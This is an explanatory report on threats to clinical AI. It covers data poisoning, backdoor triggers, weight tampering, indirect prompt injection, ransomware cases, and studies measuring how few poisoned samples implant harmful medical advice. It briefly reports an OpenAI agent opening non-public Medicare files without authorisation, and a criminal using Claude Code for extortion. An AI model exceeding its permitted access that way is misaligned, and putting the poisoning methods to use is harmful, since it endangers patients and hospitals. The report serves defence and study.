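# Securing Clinical AI Against Criminal and State Attackers

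## What clinical AI does and where it can be tampered with

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to inform, prepare or carry out patient care. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer has fitted to examples such as past scans with their diagnoses, past patients with their outcomes, or very large amounts of text. Hospitals have long had to guard their computers against people who steal records or lock systems for ransom. With clinical AI, they must also guard against people who can alter treatment by changing what a model learns, what it receives or what appears on the screen.

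### The kinds of clinical AI and their use

Image-reading tools mark suspected findings on a scan or microscope slide, or give it a score. Risk scores estimate a patient's chance of deteriorating, using the vital signs, test results and history in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient records, orders and results. Ambient scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note. Patient chatbots answer questions from the public. AI agents are language models that can also use software tools, for example to search a record or prepare an order. Some devices adjust treatment themselves. For example, an automated insulin pump changes the dose based on glucose sensor readings, without anyone approving each change.

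The fullest count of AI use in US hospitals comes from a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI. The share using generative AI, which produces new text or images, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025.

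| Kind of clinical AI | Who acts on the output | US hospitals reporting it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Note-writing tools | The clinician who signs the note, and everyone who reads it later | 73% |
| Risk scores for inpatients | Ward staff | 70% |
| Image readers | Radiologists and the doctors who treat the patient | 55% |
| Patient chatbots | The patient, directly | 32% |
| Agents connected to the EHR | A clinician who approves, or nobody | Not among the survey's 16 uses |
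| Devices that adjust treatment | Nobody; the device acts | Not among the survey's 16 uses |

These are counts of hospitals that have a tool, and a hospital that has a tool may not use it on every patient. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported on a study in which only 32% of the clinicians with a note-writing tool used it for more than half of their visits. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI use in their practice, but only 28% used AI to summarise charts and 17% to help with diagnosis. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used records from the app marketplace of Epic, the largest US supplier of EHRs, and found that 62.6% of Epic hospitals had adopted a note-writing tool as of June 2025, though that includes hospitals whose parent system was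 still rolling the tool out.

Three-quarters of radiology departments in the United Kingdom use AI, and 58% use it to help pick out features on scans, according to *More work than relief*, AuntMinnieEurope's article on the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census. The College noted that only 11% use it to draft reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The paper sorts devices by specialty, so its totals do not show how many adjust treatment on their own. The FDA's list also leaves out much of the AI that hospitals run. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised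 any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Data on agents are the scarcest, partly because it is unclear which products belong in the category. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Dragon Copilot, which began as a note-writing tool and now also produces referral letters, after-visit summaries and EHR updates. In October, the FDA (2026) was still taking comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices that also covers agentic systems.

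### One scan, from the scanner to the prescription

The following invented case combines AI tools for image interpretation, chart summaries and treatment recommendations. Between a third and just over half of US hospitals reported each kind of tool in 2025.

A man comes to the emergency department short of breath. A radiographer takes a chest CT scan, and the scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive. A model from an outside firm receives a copy and returns a high score for a clot in the lung arteries. A language model that comes with the EHR then writes a summary using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents at the time of the question and the model answers from them. Here the software fetches the score, the man's blood results and drug list, a letter from his family doctor, and the hospital's dosing protocol for anticoagulants (drugs that stop clots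 from growing). The summary ends with a proposed anticoagulant and dose. The doctor on duty reads the summary and approves it, and the order goes to the pharmacy.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting software prepare a medication change but requiring a clinician to approve it before the drug list changes.

An untreated clot can kill the man, and an anticoagulant he does not need can make him bleed. An attacker could tamper with the chain at six points to make either outcome more likely.

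The earliest place to tamper is the training data. Long before the man fell ill, the outside firm gathered and labelled thousands of scans. Anyone who could add scans to that collection, or relabel some of them, could train the model to miss clots under conditions they chose. This attack, called data poisoning, requires no access to the hospital.

The finished model is a file that someone could change on its way from the firm to the hospital's server, or while it is stored there. Goh and colleagues point to the public repositories from which developers download free models. An attacker can edit the weights of such a model so that it gives false medical information but still scores as usual on benchmarks.

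Attackers can also tamper with the model's inputs. Anyone who can write to the image archive can erase a clot from a scan, add one, or swap two patients' names. A subtler change produces an adversarial example, an image that looks normal to a radiologist but makes the model give a wrong result. Blood results are inputs too, so a false value for kidney function could change the dose even if the scan is genuine.

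The summary also depends on the retrieved documents. Someone who edits the dosing protocol changes the proposal for every patient whose summary draws on that protocol. The family doctor's letter comes from outside the hospital and could contain text that the language model follows as an instruction instead of treating it as data, which is called indirect prompt injection. Goh and colleagues name imported clinical notes as one place where such text could appear.

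The language model needs an account on the EHR to fetch all this. If that account can read every chart and write to every drug list, so can anyone who steals its password or takes control of the model through a planted instruction. "Excessive agency" is the usual term for permissions beyond what the task needs.

The last point where an attacker can tamper with the system is the display. Even if every earlier step is sound, an attacker who controls the software behind the doctor's screen could hide a warning, show another patient's score, or display one dose while the pharmacy receives a different one.

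The doctor's approval protects the patient only if someone checks information that the attacker has not changed. If the attacker changed the model, a radiologist who opens the original scan may well see the clot that the model missed. But if the attacker changed the scan, the radiologist sees the same false image that the model analyzed, so their agreement is no evidence that the result is correct.

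Several organisations own parts of the chain, which adds to the problem. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals with AI for image interpretation got it only from sources other than their EHR developer. For discharge summaries, by contrast, 67% relied on the EHR developer alone. In a chain like the man's, the firm that trained the image model may therefore know nothing about the summariser, and the hospital may be unable to inspect the training data of either.

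### Corruption, hijacking and manipulation

Security engineers sort harms by which of three properties an attack breaks. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read information. Availability means the system works when staff need it. Integrity means data and software stay accurate and complete, and nobody changes them without permission.

A thief who copies the man's scan breaks confidentiality. Ransomware that locks the image archive breaks availability. Goh and colleagues outline another attack on availability, in which someone repeatedly asks an AI system for an excessively detailed report on the same scan until the service slows down for everyone else. A false dose in the proposal breaks integrity, and staff may never notice it, although they would notice an outage within minutes.

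In practice, confidentiality, integrity and availability affect one another. A leak can help an attacker compromise integrity, because someone who has read a chatbot's hidden instructions can write a better prompt injection. A hospital that switches off a suspect model protects integrity but reduces availability, so designers need to decide in advance what safe state the system will enter.

Integrity attacks on AI come in three forms, and the right repair depends on which one occurred. In *corruption*, the attacker changes stored data or the model itself. In *hijacking*, the attacker takes control of the system's behaviour. In *manipulation*, the attacker gives false input to an intact system that is working as designed.

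Poisoned training scans and edited model files are examples of corruption, which persists and can affect every later patient until someone restores a clean copy. A stolen software account and a letter with a planted instruction are examples of hijacking, and the first response is to cut off access. An adversarial scan is an example of manipulation. Reinstalling the model would not help in that case because nothing is wrong with it, so the hospital has to trace the false input to its source.

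The label for an attack depends on which component is being described. A forged scan corrupts the image archive and manipulates the model that scores it. An attacker can use the dosing protocol to manipulate the language model by putting a false number in it, or to hijack the model by hiding a command in it. Staff who see only a strange proposal on the screen can't easily tell which kind of attack caused it. Goh and colleagues warn that people may mistake a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system, in which case they would look for the cause in the wrong place.

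### Why an attack differs from an ordinary error

All clinical models make mistakes, so hospitals measure how often a model is wrong and decide whether the benefit is worth it. This assumes that mistakes fall on patients more or less by chance, or at least in patterns that a large enough test will reveal. The assumption fails when an attacker chooses which case the model gets wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how badly average accuracy copes with this. Suppose that a model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on ordinary scans, *b* its accuracy on scans with the trigger, and *p* the share of test scans that happen to contain the trigger. The accuracy that a tester measures is

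*A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

If *a* is 95%, *b* is zero, and one test scan in 10,000 contains the trigger, measured accuracy drops by *p*(*a* − *b*), or just under 0.01 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 scans, sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, more than twenty times as large. More likely, *p* is exactly zero because the tester doesn't know what the trigger is, and then *A* gives no information about *b*, even though *p* is one for the patient the attacker has picked.

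Attackers also react to defences. If two checks each miss 5% of random faults, and do so independently, together they miss only 0.25%. But an attacker who can test inputs against both checks will search for the rare input that passes both, and needs only one. Goh and colleagues propose several independent layers of defence, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on the layers being independent. Two filters that search for the same suspicious phrases will probably miss the same rewording. A better pair is a filter and an account that has no permission to change drug lists, because no rewording can give the account that permission.

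Goh and colleagues report that models trained on poisoned data score about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. They hope that harder tests of clinical reasoning will reveal hidden flaws, since a tampered model may answer an exam question correctly but still make mistakes in a complicated treatment plan. Such tests may catch false information that affects many of a model's answers. They seem unlikely to catch a backdoor, which has no effect unless a question contains the trigger, however difficult the question is. Goh and colleagues also call for tests aimed specifically at backdoors, but their article is a viewpoint and gives no detection rates for either approach.

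Hospitals mainly check their AI for error. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, 74% for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after launch. The office gave no figure for security testing. Of the groups accountable for evaluation, hospitals named IT staff least often, at 41%. Public discussion has a similar emphasis. Nayan and colleagues classified 6,514 Reddit posts about the risks of healthcare AI and found that nearly a third concerned human oversight and only 0.24% the security of agents and workflows. These posts are evidence of what people worry about, not of how often attacks happen.

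Accuracy testing is still useful. An inaccurate model harms patients even without an attacker, and a hospital that knows a model's normal error rate might notice a broad change. It is much less likely to notice a change that affects one patient. Staff who know that a model misses one clot in twenty will probably take the next missed clot for another mistake and have little reason to call the security team.

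## Who attacks healthcare and what they could gain from altering its AI

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can reach and change. A hospital needs one because different attackers endanger the same AI tool in different ways. For example, a ransomware gang wants staff to notice its attack at once, while a nurse who steals opioids wants to go unnoticed.

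### Ransomware groups

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals then sell the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so they can still demand money from a hospital that restores its systems from backups. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on attacks against US hospitals, describes how operators write the software and affiliates pay to use it. An affiliate needs no medical knowledge, because encryption works the same way whatever the database contains.

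The FBI received 460 ransomware reports about healthcare organisations in 2025, up from 238 the year before (Dilworth, 2026, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*). Some of the rise could come from victims being more willing to report. Ransomware groups seem to prefer hospitals with more money. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that the 163 US hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 had average net operating revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for 4,368 others. However, richer hospitals also tend to be larger, with more staff to deceive and more machines to break into, so the difference doesn't prove that attackers chose them for their revenue.

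On 19 February 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center. The health system closed all 35 of its clinics, cancelled elective procedures and lost access to its EHR, as Lyngaas reported in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*. Part of the outage was precautionary, because managers took down every IT system while they assessed the damage. Emergency departments stayed open.

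The University of Mississippi Medical Center's *'This has pulled us together'* (2026) describes how staff worked on paper. The cancer centre restarted chemotherapy after four days. Nurses wrote out every order and dose by hand, although some had never charted on paper, and a ward pharmacist double-checked the prescriptions. Eight days into the attack, Woodward told staff in *Cyberattack Update* (2026) that the EHR would return the next day and the clinics would reopen on 2 March.

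The attackers left a ransom demand, but the hospital would not disclose the amount, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackers demand ransom from U of Mississippi Medical Center*. In March, a group called Medusa claimed the attack on its website and asked for $800,000 within a week. Comparitech could not verify the claim, and the hospital did not acknowledge it (*Cybercriminals say they hacked UMMC, demand ransom*). Officials later said that nobody had paid, according to Dilworth (2026) in *No ransoms paid in cyberattacks on UMMC and IHL, officials say*. State senator Nicole Boyd made the slightly narrower claim that no state taxpayer money went to the attackers.

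The attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe on the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026 looked like a technical fault at first. Staff realised it was deliberate when they found encrypted databases, the hospital's director said in Journal du Net's *Le CHU de la Guadeloupe déclenche le plan blanc après une cyberattaque*. The hospital suspended radiotherapy on safety grounds, cancelled Monday's chemotherapy and postponed surgery, while emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. France's cybersecurity agency suspected ransomware. Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, reported that investigators were checking whether the attackers got in through an IT supplier compromised months earlier. As of that report, the culprit was unknown and the hospital said it had received no ransom demand.

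### States and groups linked to them

Attackers wiped devices at Stryker, a US maker of surgical equipment, hospital beds and defibrillators, with no apparent financial motive. On 11 March 2026, Stryker said that a cyberattack had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. The company reported no sign of ransomware or malware and believed it had contained the incident. It told employees that the disruption was severe and affected every laptop and system connected to its network.

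The larger numbers come from Handala, a pro-Iranian hacking group that claimed responsibility. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, phones and other devices, stolen 50 terabytes of data and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. SecurityWeek's *MedTech Giant Stryker Crippled by Iran-Linked Hacker Attack* notes that the group's claims are often hard to verify, and that many security researchers believe it is a front for hackers sponsored by the Iranian government. On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026).

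The attackers reportedly used Stryker's own device-management software, which lets an IT department configure phones and laptops from one console and erase them remotely if they are lost. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can send the same erase command to every device. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes people on Reddit, apparently Stryker employees, who said that the attackers had pushed a reset to computers and phones. One said that staff had to remove Intune, Microsoft's device-management tool, from their personal phones. These posts are unconfirmed, but they fit with Stryker's statement that it found no malware, since an attacker who can use the company's own erase command doesn't need malware to wipe its devices.

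The attack had no reported effect on Stryker's connected medical products, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Fight Comes to Our Shores* (2026). Hospitals still had to work out which of their equipment and services depended on the company. A threat analyst on the institute's panel thought pro-Iranian groups choose medical suppliers because such attacks cause fear. If so, Handala wanted publicity as much as any ransomware gang does, and got it by putting its logo on Stryker's login pages.

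State hackers also use criminal tools. Dilworth mentions an investigation that tied a state-backed North Korean operation to Medusa attacks on a company in the Middle East and a US healthcare organisation. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, spread by itself to organisations nobody had singled out. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals had about 6% fewer total admissions per day.

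A state that wants to harm a particular person, such as an exiled opponent or a foreign official, could gain more from altering a clinical AI than from causing an outage. A wrong dose or a missed finding might pass for a medical mistake. The attackers would need to know where the person receives care and which tools the doctors use, and they would have to get the change past them. That takes more patience and better intelligence than most gangs have. It would also be an unreliable way to kill someone, because a second blood test or an attentive pharmacist could reveal the error in time.

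### Fraudsters, drug diverters and insiders

A clinic may be able to commit billing fraud without breaking into any system. It legitimately sends scans, notes and diagnosis codes to an insurer, so if the insurer uses AI to judge the claim, the clinic controls the model's input. Finlayson and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). They noted that some providers already exaggerate diagnoses to earn higher payments, which is known as upcoding, and that an adversarial example could serve the same purpose. A clinic could also set up a note-writing tool to record more examination findings than the doctor made, so that the note supports a larger bill. The false findings would stay in the patient's record and mislead later doctors and any AI that summarises it.

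Drug diversion means taking controlled medicines out of the supply meant for patients, for personal use or for sale. Most known cases involve physical theft. David Kwiatkowski, a US hospital technician sentenced in 2013, stole syringes of the painkiller fentanyl and left contaminated replacements that infected dozens of patients with hepatitis C. AI gives diverters new systems to tamper with. Hospitals use software to flag unusual withdrawals from drug cabinets, and a diverter would benefit if that software learned to treat their withdrawals as normal. An AI agent that prepares prescriptions is a more direct target, because a patient could try to manipulate it into prescribing a higher dose. Security researchers have tested this kind of manipulation on Doctronic, an AI service for patients.

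Insiders are employees, contractors and suppliers' staff with legitimate access, and they may have any of these motives or a grievance. In March 2020, Christopher Dobbins, a former executive of a US medical-supplies company, used a fake account he had created while working there to edit more than 100,000 of the company's records. His changes delayed shipments of protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The attack did not involve AI, but it was an integrity attack by someone who knew which records mattered. A hospital insider would have similar knowledge. For example, a pharmacist knows which doses a colleague will question, and an engineer who maintains a risk score knows how far its threshold can move before ward staff complain.

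| Attacker | Gain from locking or wiping systems | Possible gain from altering AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware group | A payment, often within weeks | Payment from a hospital that no longer trusts its records |
| Billing fraudster | None | Higher payments, for as long as nobody notices |
| Drug diverter | Little | A prescription, or a warning that never appears |
| State service or linked group | Disruption and publicity | Sabotage, or harm to one patient, that passes for error |
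| Insider | Revenge | Any of the above, with less effort |

### What outages do to patients

Ransomware groups can kill patients without altering any records. The best estimate of deaths comes from the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matched ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38%.

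The study's design supports a causal reading. In their working paper, McGlave and colleagues identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They compared each attacked hospital, before and during the attack, with hospitals elsewhere in the same state, leaving out close neighbours that might have taken in diverted patients. Attacked hospitals differed from others in size and location, but nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted when an attack would come. They also focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, which addresses the objection that hospitals turn away milder cases during an attack and so end up with a sicker group.

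The percentage is relative to a fairly low starting rate, so the absolute number is smaller than the percentage suggests. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put the number at 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The count excludes younger patients and those with other insurance.

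The effect on neighbouring hospitals is less clear. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) found more ambulance arrivals and longer waits at two emergency departments near a health system that spent a month under attack. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighbouring facilities during an attack. McGlave and colleagues, however, found no rise in mortality among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Both results could be right, because cardiac arrests are a small share of admissions and deaths caused by delays of minutes in treating them would barely change the average for all patients. The 4.5% figure also comes from a short period, so a few patients could have changed it considerably.

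Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and collected 316 harms, 184 of them from Reddit posts. They could check the posts for relevance but not for truth. The published cases show how an outage injures people. Doctors reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory, and patients partway through radiotherapy missed sessions, which gives a tumour time to regrow. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. The review also reports 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death from the 2024 attack on a supplier of blood tests to British hospitals.

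Switching off a single suspect AI tool would probably do less harm than a full outage, because staff would still have the records and scans, but none of these studies measured this.

### Whether criminals will keep to ransomware

There is a simple economic case that ransomware groups will leave clinical AI alone. Let *R* be the ransom, *q* the chance that the victim pays, and *C* the cost of the attack. The expected profit is

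*qR* − *C*.

John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, told Dilworth that he believes fewer than half of victims pay. If one in three pays a demand of $800,000, an attack brings in about $267,000 on average before costs. Groups can also repeat attacks quickly. Dilworth cites a Microsoft report on several cases in which Medusa broke in, copied the data and locked the systems within 24 hours.

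An outage also puts the hospital under great pressure to pay. A 2020 attack left the University of Vermont Medical Center without its EHR for 28 days and cost it about $65 million, or $2.3 million a day. At that rate, an $800,000 ransom equals about eight hours of disruption, although losses would continue after payment while the hospital checked and rebuilt its systems.

Altering an AI's output is less attractive to a gang than this. While the change stays secret, *q* is zero, because nobody pays to stop something they don't know about. Once the gang reveals it, the hospital can switch the tool off and have radiologists read the scans without it. *C* is also higher, because the gang has to learn how the tool fits into care and make a change that clinicians will believe. The gang would also risk more police attention if a patient died. At least one group seems to worry about its reputation.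 After an attack in October 2026 forced the University of New Mexico's hospitals to divert ambulances, the hackers who claimed it posted several apologies, as Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*.

The argument is persuasive for gangs that live on ransoms, but it hardly applies to other attackers. Secrecy ruins the plan for a gang, but a billing fraudster depends on it because the fraud earns money only while the change stays secret. A state that wants to injure someone doesn't need a ransom.

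Even gangs might turn to altering data if locking systems and leaking stolen data bring in less money. Riggi said that more health systems can now refuse to pay because they keep robust backups and prepare to treat patients offline. He also advises against paying for stolen data, since criminals may publish it anyway. A gang could instead change some laboratory values or a dosing protocol, prove that it had done so, and offer to sell the hospital a list of every change. Backups would help only if the hospital knew when the changes began, because later copies would contain them. Meanwhile, staff would have to treat every record, and every AI summary based on one, as possibly false.

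One weakness of that kind of extortion is that the hospital cannot know whether the list is complete, so it would have to check the records even after paying. A hospital that buys a decryption key can see whether the files open. A panicked hospital might still pay for the list, especially if it had no other way to narrow the search. A gang could even demand money for changes it never made, although a hospital with reliable logs could find out that the claim was false.

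### How AI lowers attackers' costs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, the emergency services and government. The criminal used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal, read victims' financial records to set the ransom, and write the threatening notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and didn't encrypt anything. Because the misused product was its own, Anthropic had unusually good evidence of what Claude had done, but outsiders can't easily check the account.

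The campaign matters mainly because one person could do work that used to take a team, such as reading thousands of stolen documents to find the valuable ones. Nebu Varghese, a security consultant interviewed by The National, said that AI agents can now find weaknesses and carry out ransomware attacks in days instead of weeks, though this is his professional opinion and not a measurement. The Medusa cases show that a practised group could already finish within a day of getting in, so AI probably helps less skilled attackers most.

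Faster attackers also leave hospitals less time to install updates. In November 2026, hospitals rushed to patch Java, which many other programs run on. Such updates are harder for hospitals than for most organisations because old medical equipment may stop working with the new version, a problem The National also describes.

Language models may help integrity attackers most by reducing the medical expertise they need. A gang that wanted to falsify kidney results used to need someone who knew which values a doctor would find plausible and which drugs depended on them. A language model can supply much of that knowledge. It can't supply the hospital's local habits, such as which alerts the staff ignore, but an attacker who has stolen a few months of records could use it to look for them. This lowers *C* in the ransomware calculation without raising *q*, so it makes silent tampering more attractive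 to fraudsters and states than to gangs.

Some intrusions are unintentional. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files without authorisation on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though no criminal was behind it. A security team that finds an unfamiliar agent in its logs has to respond before it knows whether anyone meant harm.

### Whether anyone has already done it

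The accounts of the Mississippi, Stryker and Guadeloupe attacks contain no confirmed case of a criminal changing a clinical AI's output. The patient harms that Straw and colleagues describe come mainly from leaked records and systems that stopped working. But none of these sources were written to investigate AI tampering, so it may still have happened.

Hospitals could easily miss a case of altered data, because a database with a few false values still opens normally. The US health department requires hospitals to report a breach of unsecured health information within 60 days if it affects 500 people or more, and an attack that altered one patient's risk score would fall far below that threshold. Investigators also tend to look for other things. In Mississippi, vice chancellor LouAnn Woodward told a radio station that her teams were trying to learn what the attackers had encrypted or copied.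 She named the integrity of patient data as the next concern after restoring care, but she may have used "integrity" loosely, since the rest of her answer was about encryption and theft.

An outage can also hide an alteration. The Mississippi nursing director responsible for quality said the hospital had suspended its normal auditing while staff worked on paper. After such an outage, staff have to reconcile days of handwritten notes and orders with the electronic record, and they will make some mistakes. An attacker's false entry would be hard to tell from a typing error. Staff may also leave problems unreported. In Reddit posts that Straw and colleagues collected, some hospital workers said they had felt unable to report problems during an attack because they feared for their jobs.

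These reasons would apply even if there were no undetected cases, so they are not evidence that any exist. To find out, a hospital would need to compare what the clinician saw with saved records of the input, model version and output for each patient.

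## Corrupting training data and model weights

A hospital that saves every version of a model can prove that a file has changed since installation. But if an attacker corrupted the training data or edited the weights before delivery, every saved version contains the same fault, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### From a false example to a missed diagnosis

Poisoning starts with access to a source of training data. An attacker might upload scans as a hospital technician, edit a public web page, or label examples for a contractor. The attacker then adds examples that teach the model a false pattern, such as scans that show a clot but are labeled "no clot". The developer trains a model on these examples along with the rest of the data, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. The developer tests the model,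 sees a normal score and releases it. Patients are harmed only when their cases fit the false pattern.

The harm depends on the kind of error the attacker introduces. Wrong labels scattered at random make the model worse at everything, which an ordinary accuracy test can detect. A targeted error affects one subject, such as one drug or one type of tumour, and appears only in tests that cover that subject. Even those tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to include its trigger.

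An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image model by altering very few training images. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, took a public training set of 4,708 chest X-rays, added a small white square to the corner of some pneumonia images, and relabelled them as normal. With about 47 altered images, or 1% of the set, the trained model classified 98.9% of pneumonia test images with the square as normal. On images without the square it scored 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a model trained on clean data. However, these X-rays measured only 28 × 28 pixels, and a radiologist would notice a white square on a full-size scan.

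Someone could corrupt a risk score in a similar way by changing the recorded outcomes of past patients, but there is less evidence for this. Abtahi and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list experiments on image models, language models and scheduling agents, but none on a risk score trained on patient records. They describe how an insider could falsify old transplant or intensive-care records, but rate their confidence in both scenarios as low.

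### Medical misinformation in web text

Language models learn from huge numbers of web pages, which developers collect in bulk and can't check one by one. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles that an AI had written, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works.

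Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team's figures for one test of the attack. The team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or 0.001% of the text, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, a modest increase, but a developer would have little chance of noticing the cause.

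Without breaking into the developer's systems, an attacker could publish articles containing misinformation shortly before a known date on which a program copies the web, and hide the text in a page's code so that human visitors never see it. Misinformation learned in training stays in the model's weights after the page is deleted, whereas deleting a false document planted for a finished model to fetch when answering a question ends that attack.

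The poisoned models and clean ones scored similarly on the most popular open benchmarks, probably because a falsehood about vaccines would change a model's answers to few exam-style questions.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers need about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor as training sets grow, although a figure such as 0.001% suggests they would need more. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever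 the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. They taught a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

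None of these backdoors was medical, and a doctor would notice gibberish at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more examples. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training commercial models receive before release.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a doctor might believe. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 discharge notes from a US hospital's critical care units and tested them on another 200. The poisoned answers advised against COVID-19 vaccination, combined ibuprofen with the anticoagulant warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans, and gave plausible reasons. The table compares models fine-tuned on clean answers with the same models fine-tuned on poisoned ones.

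| Model | Recommends the vaccine, clean → poisoned | Recommends the dangerous drug combination | Recommends an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

The researchers found poisoned answers that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

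The poisoned and clean models mostly scored similarly on general medical questions. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after training on poisoned drug data and 80.8% after training on clean data. The gap was wider on PubMedQA, which draws on research papers, where the poisoned model scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%. However, a hospital that buys the poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with. Its 61.2% would look ordinary, since a clean GPT-4o fine-tuned to recommend medical tests scored 61.6%.

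Yang and colleagues also attacked models without changing their weights, by adding malicious text to the hidden instructions that a third-party product sends with each question. The attack cut GPT-4's rate of recommending the vaccine from 100% to 4%. A hospital could undo this attack by restoring the original instructions, but a poisoned model gives bad advice even with clean ones.

In the fine-tuning attack, harm grew with the *share* of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% were poisoned. A difference between the attacks may explain why this seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. Yang's team used no trigger, so the clean examples counteracted the poisoned ones by giving opposite answers to the same questions. In a backdoor attack such as Souly's, the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the poisoned examples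 teach. If this explanation is right, targeted errors should be easiest to plant on subjects with little clean text, such as rare diseases.

Abtahi and colleagues state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, with success rates typically of at least 60%. They took those figures from other researchers' laboratory studies, many of which were not medical, and ran no attacks of their own. For example, the paper lists one set of language-model results under clinical documentation and diagnosis, although the experiments used standard language datasets.

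Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but this figure and the paper's eight attack scenarios are their own judgement. In one scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms, AI scribes write the false histories into the EHR, and the health system later trains its models on them. The team estimates that recruiting would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but knows of no precedent for such an attack.

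### Editing weights directly

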